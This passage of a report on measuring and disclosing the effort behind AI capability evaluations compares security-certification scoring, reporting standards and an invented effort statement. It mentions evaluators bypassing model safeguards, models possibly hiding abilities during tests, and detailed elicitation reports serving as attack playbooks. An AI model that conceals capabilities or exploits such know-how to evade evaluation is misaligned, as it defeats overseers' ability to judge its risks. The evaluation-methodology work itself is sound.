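| Equipment | Scaffold, training data and hardware | A purpose-built scaffold (specialised) | 4 |
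| Total | | | 21 |

A total of 21 is in the High band. If the team then publishes its scaffold, with everything useful from the developer's notes built in, a proficient user (3 points) could get the same result in an afternoon (0) with public information (0), less than a day's access (1) and a free download (0). The total is now 4, which is Basic, although the model hasn't changed. A score is therefore ambiguous unless the report states whether it covers discovering how to get the result (21 here) or repeating it (4). As with replacement cost, the lower figure matters more for misuse.

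Points for knowledge and access reflect how hard these would be for an outsider to get, so a higher score on these two factors can go with less effort by the evaluator. An evaluator inside the company who uses closely guarded training records would get 11 points for knowledge, but the records probably made the job easier. A team that reached the same result without the records would score lower despite doing more work.

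The table also has no entry for tokens or attempts. A team that starts 10,000 attempts in an afternoon gets the same score as one that starts ten, unless the larger number moves it to a higher equipment level. The smart-card rules use purchase price as the main guide to that level. Equipment costing up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything above that is bespoke. Evaluators could set similar price bands for inference, but a team just above a boundary would then score several points more than one just below it.

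### Adding up ranks

The levels within each factor are ranks. Scoring an expert 3 points above a proficient person implies that the difference in expertise equals some amount of time, but on the time scale 3 points is both the step from one week to one month and the step from one month to two. Any time beyond six months gets 19 points, so seven months and seven years score the same.

Assigning different points to the levels of each factor could reverse the order of two efforts, even if the levels kept the same ranks. Suppose a layman works for three months with unlimited access, public information and standard equipment, which scores 10. An expert works for a week with easy access and otherwise the same resources, which scores 8 (1 for time, 6 for expertise and 1 for access). If an expert were worth 9 points instead of 6, the second effort would score 11 and rank above the first. Common Criteria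 states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

Smart-card certifiers can at least adjust their table based on many real evaluations. Elicitors would need comparable evidence, for example from experiments where teams with different skills, time and tools try to recover abilities that the experimenters have hidden. Until they have it, reporting the five levels separately seems better than adding them up. "Five weeks, proficient, restricted information, moderate access, specialised scaffold" fits on one line, and readers can compare it with another team's effort factor by factor.

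### Disagreement between raters

Raters who agree on the facts can still score the same five weeks of work differently, because the definitions leave room for judgement. In the fictional evaluation, one rater might treat the scaffold as standard equipment because the team assembled it from public parts, which would lower the total from 21 (High) to 17 (Moderate). Another might call the engineer an expert and the scaffold bespoke, which would raise it to 27 (Beyond High).

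Even the official methodology is inconsistent in its pass-number example. It gives the attack 1 point in total, but the table would give it 2, one for taking more than a day and up to a week and one for access that the example describes as "easy". The methodology then treats the total as too low to count as Basic, although its table of bands puts everything from 0 to 9 in Basic.

In smart-card certification, the laboratory has to justify its ratings, and the developer can challenge them. If they can't agree after discussion, the certification body decides. AI evaluators have no such body for disputes over elicitation effort, so a team's score would usually be its own opinion.

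Averaging several raters' scores gives a single figure but doesn't establish what the levels mean. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) examined whether scoring systems made for software weaknesses suit attacks on language models. Three language models rated each attack, and the researchers averaged the scores. If evaluators averaged effort ratings, they would also need to report the spread, since an average of 21 could come from three scores of 21 or from 15, 21 and 27.

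### Rating a failure

The biggest difficulty in using these ratings for elicitation is that certifiers give points to attacks, and an evaluator who reports that a model lacks an ability has no successful attempt to rate. If the fictional team had failed after its five weeks, 21 points would describe the resources it had used. The ability, if it exists, could still take fewer than 21 points of effort to elicit, because the easiest route determines the rating and the team may have spent its five weeks on a harder one. A single demonstration and a day of fine-tuning, for example, might have been enough.

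Smart-card evaluators estimate how long an attack would take separately from how long they spent on it, and the estimate can be longer or shorter than the time spent. The rules allow them to extrapolate beyond about four months if they can justify it with measurements, even though a laboratory is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product. An AI evaluator could extrapolate in a similar way, but only if the model occasionally succeeds.

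Common Criteria evaluators often find no successful attack, and the product then gets its certificate. The certificate depends partly on rules for how they search. At the lower levels, they look for known weaknesses in sources such as security bulletins. At the higher levels, they also search conference papers and university theses. For the two highest levels, they must plan which design documents to examine and how. The smart-card guidance suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at the highest level, and a laboratory that departs from this must explain why.

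The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) says that evaluators are not expected to test weaknesses that would take more attack potential to exploit than the level being evaluated. A certificate of resistance to Moderate attackers is therefore not evidence about resistance to stronger attackers.

A prescribed search would suit negative findings in AI better than a points total. iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard, EN 17640, that comes close to this. It defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work each task should take, so that they can plan a fixed-length evaluation. A similar standard for elicitation might require a proficient engineer to spend 20 hours reading failed transcripts, try three scaffolds and fine-tune on at least 16 demonstrations. If two teams followed it and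 both reported failure, readers would know they had done roughly the same work.

Even then, a failed elicitation would probably be weaker evidence than a failed attack on a certified product. At the higher levels, security evaluators can examine the product's design for weak points. No comparable design document lists a language model's abilities, because the developer trained the model rather than designing each ability.

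### Revising the table, and the first use for AI

A points table goes out of date as tools improve. According to the smart-card rules, computing power increases, tools get cheaper and easier to obtain, and new tools appear. Common Criteria (2013) records five versions of the smart-card document between April 2007 and May 2013, and the Joint Interpretation Library issued version 3.2.1 in February 2024. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) is the second version of the European Union's edition.

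The general methodology changes more slowly, but the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a revised edition of their version, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in May 2026. Reports therefore need to give the edition of the table alongside each score.

An elicitation table would probably need more frequent revisions, because published scaffolds and better-trained models can quickly make expertise and bespoke tools unnecessary. A table that still gave points for them would overstate the effort. Frequent revisions would avoid this but make this year's evaluations harder to compare with last year's, unless someone rescored the old ones.

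At least one official project applies attack potential to AI. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), part of the same series of security standards, describes a planned standard numbered 25959. The planned standard will define an attack-potential table for image recognition based on deep learning, for uses such as face recognition, self-driving cars and video surveillance, and allows for use in other fields. The project was still active in March 2026, when ISO/IEC (2026) listed it in a working-group paper.

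The planned table is for rating attacks on image-recognition systems. No standards body appears to have published one for elicitation, where the aim is to make a model perform as well as possible. The ISO/IEC work could still be useful to whoever writes one, since it also involves deciding how to score access to a model and knowledge of its training.

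## What reporting standards ask evaluators to disclose

No standards body appears to have published a points table for elicitation effort, but five documents from 2025 and 2026 set out what evaluators should do, record or publish when they test a model. These demands are separate, since a rule can require a team to work hard on elicitation without requiring it to record that effort, and a team can keep a complete record without showing it to outsiders.

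### Who wrote the standards and whom they bind

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, comes closest to being binding. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models. According to NAAIMES, the international network of government evaluators, appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result comes from the model and not from a fault in the test, such as the deleted reasoning in ARC-AGI-3. External validity means that the result also holds under real conditions.

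The appendix also requires signatories to match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the risk scenario they are testing, and to give their testing teams enough time, staff and computing power. Signatories have to tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model, but they don't have to give a total for hours, tokens or money.

A month later, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) set out a standard for what a company's published reports should disclose about benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. Its eight authors include staff of METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard is voluntary, but outsiders can use it to grade a company's report. The grade covers only the reporting, so a team that spent one afternoon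 on prompts could do well if it described that work thoroughly.

Three questions on the STREAM checklist concern elicitation. They ask for the exact model version, for the safety mitigations active during the test and any adaptations to elicitation, and for a description of the elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail". Other questions ask for the number of evaluation runs and for results under alternative test conditions. Those results can reveal something about effort, since comparing scores with and without a new scaffold shows how much the work on it raised them. The checklist's only question about time is how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before release, so the answer doesn't show how long anyone spent on the prompts.

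NIST released the initial public draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NAAIMES was still citing that draft in July. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews each practice in the draft. The draft lists performance optimisation, NIST's term for elicitation, as a principle of test design, alongside comparability, external validity and cost control. It treats the number of trials per task as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) says the draft also covers limits on an agent's budget in tokens, time and cost.

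The NIST draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and researchers at Princeton University strongly endorse it. They want transcripts mainly to check safety and reliability, but transcripts are also good evidence of run effort because a reader can count the attempts and estimate the tokens. Transcripts of the final runs don't reveal development effort. If a team tried 30 scaffolds and published only the runs from the last one, readers won't know about the other 29.

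For *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues screened 748 papers on evaluation practice, kept 52, and condensed the 730 recommendations they extracted into a reporting framework. They also interviewed 12 people who work on evaluations or use them, and built an online platform that puts published results into a common format. The standard deliberately lets evaluators leave fields blank and still produce a usable card.

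The Evaluation Cards framework includes resource and cost accounting, but the platform's reproducibility check relies mainly on the settings for temperature, top-p (another control on randomness), maximum tokens, prompt template and reasoning. The token limit usually applies to each response rather than to the whole attempt, so an agent that calls the model 100 times with a limit of 8,000 tokens could write 800,000 tokens and read many more.

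Reuel and colleagues left pilot runs and changes made during testing to other records, such as preregistrations, in which evaluators commit to a plan before they start. They reasoned that evaluators won't adopt a form with fields for information nobody publishes. They are probably right, but most development effort goes into pilot runs and changes made during testing, so an evaluator could fill in every platform field on a card and still leave most of that effort unreported.

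The NAAIMES guidance of July 2026 is also voluntary, and it asks for the most detail about development. Besides keeping a log of every iteration, evaluators should record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones. They should also document the number of trials per task, the rule for combining them, the company that served the model, and any attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. They should report the reasoning-effort setting alongside the results. For most of the other items, the guidance tells evaluators to keep a record so that others can judge whether the test was fair. It does not specify how much of that record they should publish.

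Its scope is narrow too. Besides agent tests, it leaves out expert red teaming and human uplift studies, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance. These are some of the evaluations that take the most human work. AISI reports that the network will work on further guidance, with particular attention to agents. NIST has started on uplift studies: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft in November 2026, with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now has in its name.)

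### What they request, unit by unit

The table compares the requests. The STREAM column covers the checklist, and the NIST column covers the two comments on the draft. A dash means that the checklist or comments do not name the unit.

| Unit | EU code | STREAM | NIST draft | Evaluation Cards | NAAIMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-time | Enough staff and time, but no total | Only the time for interpreting results | Time limits for agents, not hours of staff work | Nothing beyond general resource accounting | — |
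| Tokens | Enough computing power, but no total | — | Token limits for agents | Maximum tokens and reasoning setting | Reasoning-effort setting |
| Attempts | — | Number of evaluation runs | Trials per task | Scoring rule, such as pass@1 | Trials per task and how to combine them |
| Rounds of improvement | — | Results under alternative conditions | Performance optimisation, with no count | — | Every iteration, including discarded settings |
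| Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuning as a technique, with no quantity | — | — | — | — |
| Money | — | — | Cost limits for agents | Resource and cost accounting | — |
| Inherited tools | — | Exact model version | — | Model and benchmark versions | Model version, provider and code version |

No entry calls for the total person-hours spent on elicitation, the number of fine-tuning examples or the effort spent building inherited tools. STREAM's "sufficient detail" arguably covers the first two, but a company and an outside grader could easily disagree about whether a report without them is detailed enough. An explicit question would settle it.

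The standards mostly cover information that software already records. Configuration files contain attempts, token limits and version numbers, while staff hours are recorded in someone's calendar, if at all. This makes the disclosures easy to provide, but it means that reports cover run effort more fully than staff time. A team that spent 300 hours reading transcripts and a team that spent three could fill in most of this table identically.

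Some earlier proposals that McCaslin and colleagues review came closer to covering resources. A checklist by Paskov and colleagues includes compute budgets. The "Audit Cards" of Staufer and colleagues cover an evaluator's resource constraints, such as computing infrastructure and access to datasets. The "Foundation Model Transparency Report" of Bommasani and colleagues recommends publishing fine-tuning strategies. In McCaslin and colleagues' summary, none of the three includes staff hours.

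A team that follows the NAAIMES guidance could still work out some of the missing figures. It tags each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test, and evaluation logs usually also hold token counts and timestamps. Suppose a team's logs show 40 development runs that used an average of 30 million tokens each, and a final test that used 100 million. Development then used 1.2 billion tokens, 12 times as many as the final test. The first and last timestamps give the calendar time. A short script could calculate both figures, but not how many people were working. The two figures would give readers much more information about the search than the token limit alone.

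### Seeking agreement on minimum practices

AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes Evals-consensus, a new initiative that seeks agreement among specialists on how evaluators should work. It follows a preregistered protocol and consults people from governance, policy, universities, industry and evaluation practice. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, so they can change their minds without pressure to defer to a senior colleague in a meeting.

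A reporting rule doesn't require specialists to agree on minimum requirements. For example, holding tasks back for the final test is easy with thousands of multiple-choice questions but hard with a few dozen long agent tasks, so specialists could reasonably disagree about whether to require it. Evaluators could instead be asked to report how many tasks they held back and whether anyone looked at those tasks before the final test. "None" would be an acceptable answer to the first question. Readers would then know which scores tuning may have inflated.

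A consensus reached this way would show that the participants think a practice should be standard, not that the practice makes results more accurate. The participants may also care more about rigour than the average evaluator, and have more time for it, because the digest invited readers to volunteer for Evals-consensus.

### Whether disclosure should be compulsory

Evaluators should be required to state their elicitation effort mainly because negative results are hard to interpret without it. McCaslin and colleagues note that reports often leave it unclear whether a low score reflects the model's limits, weak elicitation or safeguards that evaluators didn't try hard enough to bypass. They argue that clear reporting protects against both too much caution and too little. They also cite CONSORT, the common guidelines that medical researchers adopted for reporting clinical trials. Their own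 standard is voluntary, but the same reasons support making reporting mandatory.

Voluntary disclosure could be enough if readers assumed that a silent team had done very little. Any team that had done more would then want to say so, and soon only those that had done the least would stay silent. But this works only if silence is unusual, and Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the published results they grouped by model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. A missing effort figure is therefore normal and doesn't show that a team did little.

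The most practical objection to a new reporting duty is the burden on evaluators. AISI lists as an open question what evaluators with limited money, people and time should prioritise, including in elicitation. The duty would be hardest on small outside teams, which often have only a week or two with a model and would have to spend some of that time on paperwork. Reuel and colleagues observe that evaluators have historically not taken up documentation schemes that require filling in new forms by hand.

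How much work reporting takes depends on the unit. Tokens, attempts and model versions take almost none, because software can extract them, as the Evaluation Cards platform does with published results. Hours take more. If three people each spend five minutes a day on a time log for 15 working days, they use just under four of their 360 working hours, or about 1%. That seems worthwhile for a result that might decide whether a company releases a model, but perhaps not for a routine comparison of chatbots. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry, similarly proposes that disclosure be proportionate to a system's risk and potential impact. McCaslin and colleagues add that a common standard can save time, because a team on a tight release schedule no longer has to decide from scratch what to include.

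Companies may also object that effort figures expose trade secrets. This objection is strongest for fine-tuning, where the size and source of a dataset could reveal something about how the developer trains its own products. It is weaker for totals, because a rival who reads that a developer used 3,000 demonstrations and 40 rounds of improvement learns roughly how much work to plan for, but not what the demonstrations contained or which change helped. The technique descriptions already requested in STREAM would usually reveal more than these totals.

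Misuse is a more serious worry, because a report on how testers elicited a dangerous capability can show others how to do the same. ISED warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public a playbook for attacking the tested models. Even a bare total such as "one engineer, two days, public tools" could help an attacker by showing that the project needs few resources, and a long list of failed approaches shows what to skip.

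McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who may need every detail to fix the problem. Both approaches protect sensitive details but can leave readers with very little information. If an institute states only that it has seen the details, readers still don't know whether the team spent 20 hours or 2,000. The institute could fill much of this gap by confirming a range, such as 100 to 300 person-hours, and naming the broad types of technique. For a positive finding, it might withhold even the range, since readers don't need to know the effort to believe that the ability exists.

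The last objection is that requiring teams to report hours would encourage them to pad the figures, since outsiders can't check timesheets. ISED says more generally that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming. AISI reports that participants in a discussion of report templates disagreed about how flexible the templates should be.

Teams are most tempted to pad their hours when a rule sets a minimum. If a regulator accepted negative findings only after 200 hours of elicitation, many teams would report 200 hours even if they had worked fewer. Requiring teams to report their hours without setting a minimum gives them less reason to exaggerate, though still some. Asking for several units also makes exaggeration easier to catch. Suppose a team of four claims 400 person-hours, but its logs contain development runs on only five days. Four people working eight hours a day for five days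 put in 160 hours, so the team would have to account for the other 240. It might have a good explanation, such as two weeks spent building the scaffold before the first run, and an auditor could then ask to see the scaffold's version history.

This kind of check needs someone with access to the records. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a warning about companies that supply evidence of their own products' safety. Volkswagen had a legal duty to pass emissions tests on its diesel cars and report the results, but it manipulated the tests. A duty to disclose elicitation effort would have the same weakness unless outsiders could inspect at least a sample of the logs.

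## What evaluation reports disclose, with an example of a full effort statement

Recent evaluation reports often give the number of attempts a model got, and some give the dates when evaluators had access to it. Figures for the staff's work are harder to find.

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is better defended than The Last Ones and has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

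The word "completed" excludes one run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra finished 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, so its record is 11 of 11 or 11 of 12, depending on whether the interrupted run counts as an attempt. The difference hardly matters here because the model succeeded 11 times, but after 11 failures, readers would want to know how far the twelfth run had got.

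Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of compute, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The $50 figure helps in estimating what an attack might cost, but it is a poor measure of AISI's effort because it covers only one of 12 runs and none of the preparation. It also doesn't show how much work went into getting GPT-5.6 Sol further, which is the result for which effort matters most.

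SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives unusually clear dates. Access began on 26 October, OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November. The work took 15 weekdays, of which at most six could have been spent on the updated versions. SecureBio ran each model through its virology test at least ten times and excluded refusals from the scores. It also discloses that OpenAI suggested ways to elicit the model's best performance, although SecureBio chose its own methods.

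System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, contain other kinds of numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which people used Claude Mythos 5.2 on two scientific scenarios. Each scenario had 16 participants and a limit of 16 hours, or at most 256 person-hours per scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days. This estimate is also in working time, but it measures how much the model helped.

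Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its threshold for helping to make novel biological or chemical weapons. It acknowledged that participants had "significant operational issues", which it linked to particular products and tools, not necessarily to the model. Some of the model's shortfall may therefore have been spurious in METR's sense. A count of the hours participants lost to these issues would help readers judge how much of it was.

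Other passages give a conclusion in words. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" in computer security. Readers cannot tell from that sentence alone whether experts worked on the evaluation for a month or an afternoon.

A number in a system card may also describe the test instead of the elicitation. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI on an exploratory test built from 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. Those figures show the size of the test but not how well the model was prompted. OpenAI comes closer to reporting effort when it states that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a computer-use test at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The minutes come from simulations of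 response speed, so they reflect waiting time more than computation.

None of these figures counts the hours that evaluators spent improving a prompt or scaffold.

### Two audits of current practice

Reuel and colleagues used the Evaluation Cards platform to measure missing documentation on a larger scale, across 101,843 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For the typical benchmark, 10.7% of the documentation fields were filled in. Where a developer and an outside organisation had both reported results, the outside organisations' records included 16.6% of the basic settings needed for reproduction, and the developers' records included 0.0%. The platform works from converted records, so some settings may have been published but lost in conversion.

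Readers can rarely compare a result with anyone else's, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had only one reporter. Where several organisations reported results, 51.9% of the groups contained results that differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold. Unequal elicitation, different model versions or different scoring rules could explain some of those differences, but nobody can identify the cause without the settings.

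Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set out in advance how a company will manage catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. On the criteria for risk analysis and evaluation, even a company that adopted every rival's best practice would have scored only 39%.

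These ratings cover written commitments, so a company may do much more than its score suggests. Vague commitments are also hard to check. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks use phrases such as "as appropriate" for important decisions. If a framework promised "appropriate" elicitation, readers couldn't tell from an effort statement showing 40 hours of work whether the company had kept its promise. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, which may give companies a reason to avoid promising a specific amount of effort.

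### An illustrative effort statement

The statement below is invented, but it uses only fields that a standard requests or that an evaluator has already reported. In the example, an outside team tests whether a model can break into industrial control systems, using 20 held-out tasks. The model solves 9 of the tasks at least once and succeeds in 31 of 100 attempts. It fails all 25 attempts at the five tasks that require moving from one machine to another, and 18 of those attempts hit the token cap. The team concludes that it found no ability to carry out attacks across several machines.

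| Line | Entry | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | Two engineers, 180 hours: 70 on prompts and scaffold, 60 reading transcripts, 30 on fine-tuning, 20 fixing faults that affected attempts. Two security experts, 160 hours: 144 writing demonstrations, 16 advising. Total 340 | Timesheets, dates of code changes |
| Experience | Engineers: four years and one year with AI agents, none with this model. Experts: 12 and 8 years in industrial security | CVs, earlier projects |
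| Access | 15 working days | Developer's access records |
| Token cap | 20 million per attempt, counting new input, cached input and output | Configuration files |
| Tokens, development | 120 million new input, 3,420 million cached input, 60 million output | Run logs, developer's bill |
| Tokens, final test | 40 million new input, 1,140 million cached input, 20 million output | Run logs, developer's bill |
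| Attempts and selection | Five per task. A task counts as solved if an automatic checker accepts any attempt. The model gets no feedback from the checker | Logs of all runs, including crashed ones |
| Development | 14 rounds and 25 variants, each run once on 12 development tasks. The best solved 5 | Iteration log, version history |
| Fine-tuning | 48 expert demonstrations, four training runs. None improved the development score, so the final test used the original model | Dataset, training records |
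| Inherited tools | Inspect and its ReAct agent, with exact versions. A network-mapping tool from an earlier project, about 30 hours to recreate | Comparison with the public code |
| Cost | $49,528: staff $40,800 at $120 an hour, tokens $8,128, fine-tuning fees $600. Token prices of 9 November 2026 | Quantities above, saved price list |
| Still rising? | Yes. 8 tasks solved within 10 million tokens, 9 within 20 million. Last development gain in round 12 | Recalculation from run logs |

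The example uses real token prices from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which are $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. It assumes that cached input costs a tenth as much as new input.

### What a reader could infer

"Extensive elicitation with expert input, five attempts per task" would fairly describe both this evaluation and one a tenth the size. The full statement lets readers see which parts of the search received little effort.

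Transcript reading is one such place. The model wrote about 200,000 tokens per attempt, or roughly 150,000 words. At 250 words a minute, 60 hours is enough to read only six of the 300 development attempts in full. The engineers must have skimmed, looked mainly at the ends of failed runs, or had an AI model sort the transcripts. Any of these might be sensible, but the engineers could have missed a subtle fault in the scaffold.

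The claim about attacks across several machines also looks weaker than one might expect from 0 successes in 25 attempts. After five failures at one task, the model's chance of success on each attempt could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Pooling the 25 attempts lowers this upper limit to 11%, but only if the five tasks are equally hard.

The token cap is a more obvious problem, since most of those failures hit it and the score was still rising. An average attempt in the final test used 12 million tokens and cost about $20. At the same mix of tokens, rerunning the 18 capped attempts with up to 40 million tokens each would cost at most about $1,200, or 2.5% of what the team had already spent. The other lines of the statement let a reader see that the team should have run this cheap test before publishing, while a reader who had only the total cost might have thought the evaluation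 thorough.

The gap between the best development score (5 of 12, or 42%) and the 31% success rate in the final test is less worrying. Choosing the best of 25 variants on only 12 tasks could produce a gap of that size by luck. With so few tasks, the gain in round 12 may have been a single task, so it is weak evidence that more rounds would have helped.

The statement doesn't show how many different ideas the 25 variants contain; there might be 25 or five. It also doesn't show whether any demonstration included an attack across several machines. If none did, fine-tuning may have failed only because the experts wrote about something else. The statement also can't rule out that the model was hiding the ability, or that an untried technique would have worked. People who write safety cases call such challenges "defeaters", and *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends stating them openly.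 The team could add a line listing the techniques it considered but didn't try.

### How a second team could check it

The developer's bill is a good place to start because it covers every call to the model, including runs the team left out of its report. Suppose the bill shows 6 billion tokens and the logs show 4.8 billion. The 1.2 billion tokens missing from the logs are as many as the whole final test used. They might come from another project on the same account, or from variants that the team tried and didn't mention. A developer that tests its own model has no outside bill, so a second team would need access to the developer's server records to make this check.

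The second team also has to confirm which model did the work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5's safeguards complicated independent tests. In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to tell the two models' answers apart. Someone who checked only the answers could credit the wrong model with both the result and the tokens.

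Several other lines take time to check but little else. The second team can recalculate the score at each token budget, compare the number of runs started with the number reported, and compare the scaffold's code with the public version to see what the engineers changed. It can also read a sample of the demonstrations and match the four training runs to the developer's records. When checking the cost, it should also check the type of service. Anthropic charges twice as much per token for its fast mode, so a team could double most of its token bill without using more tokens.

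It could also rerun 20 of the 100 final attempts for about $400. If the true success rate is 31%, the score from 20 attempts has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the rerun would catch a badly wrong result but not a small exaggeration. Rerunning the final test can't confirm the development work.

The hours are the hardest line to verify. Code changes leave dated records, which can show whether the engineers were active on the days they claimed. Reading leaves almost no trace unless the software logs which transcripts people opened. An auditor could pick a few failed runs and ask the engineers what went wrong and what they changed as a result. Engineers who had spent 60 hours on the transcripts should be able to answer these questions for at least some of the runs. This check would probably distinguish 60 hours from 5, but it wouldn't detect a smaller gap, such as 60 from 45.

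The 30 hours for recreating the network-mapping tool are an estimate, so they can't be checked against a timesheet. A second engineer could rebuild part of the tool and time the work, but for a tool this small it would be simpler for the team to publish it.

An outside evaluator can at least invite another group to do these checks. When a company runs its own tests, its internal auditors would be the natural people to inspect timesheets and logs, but seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated scored zero on involving internal auditors.
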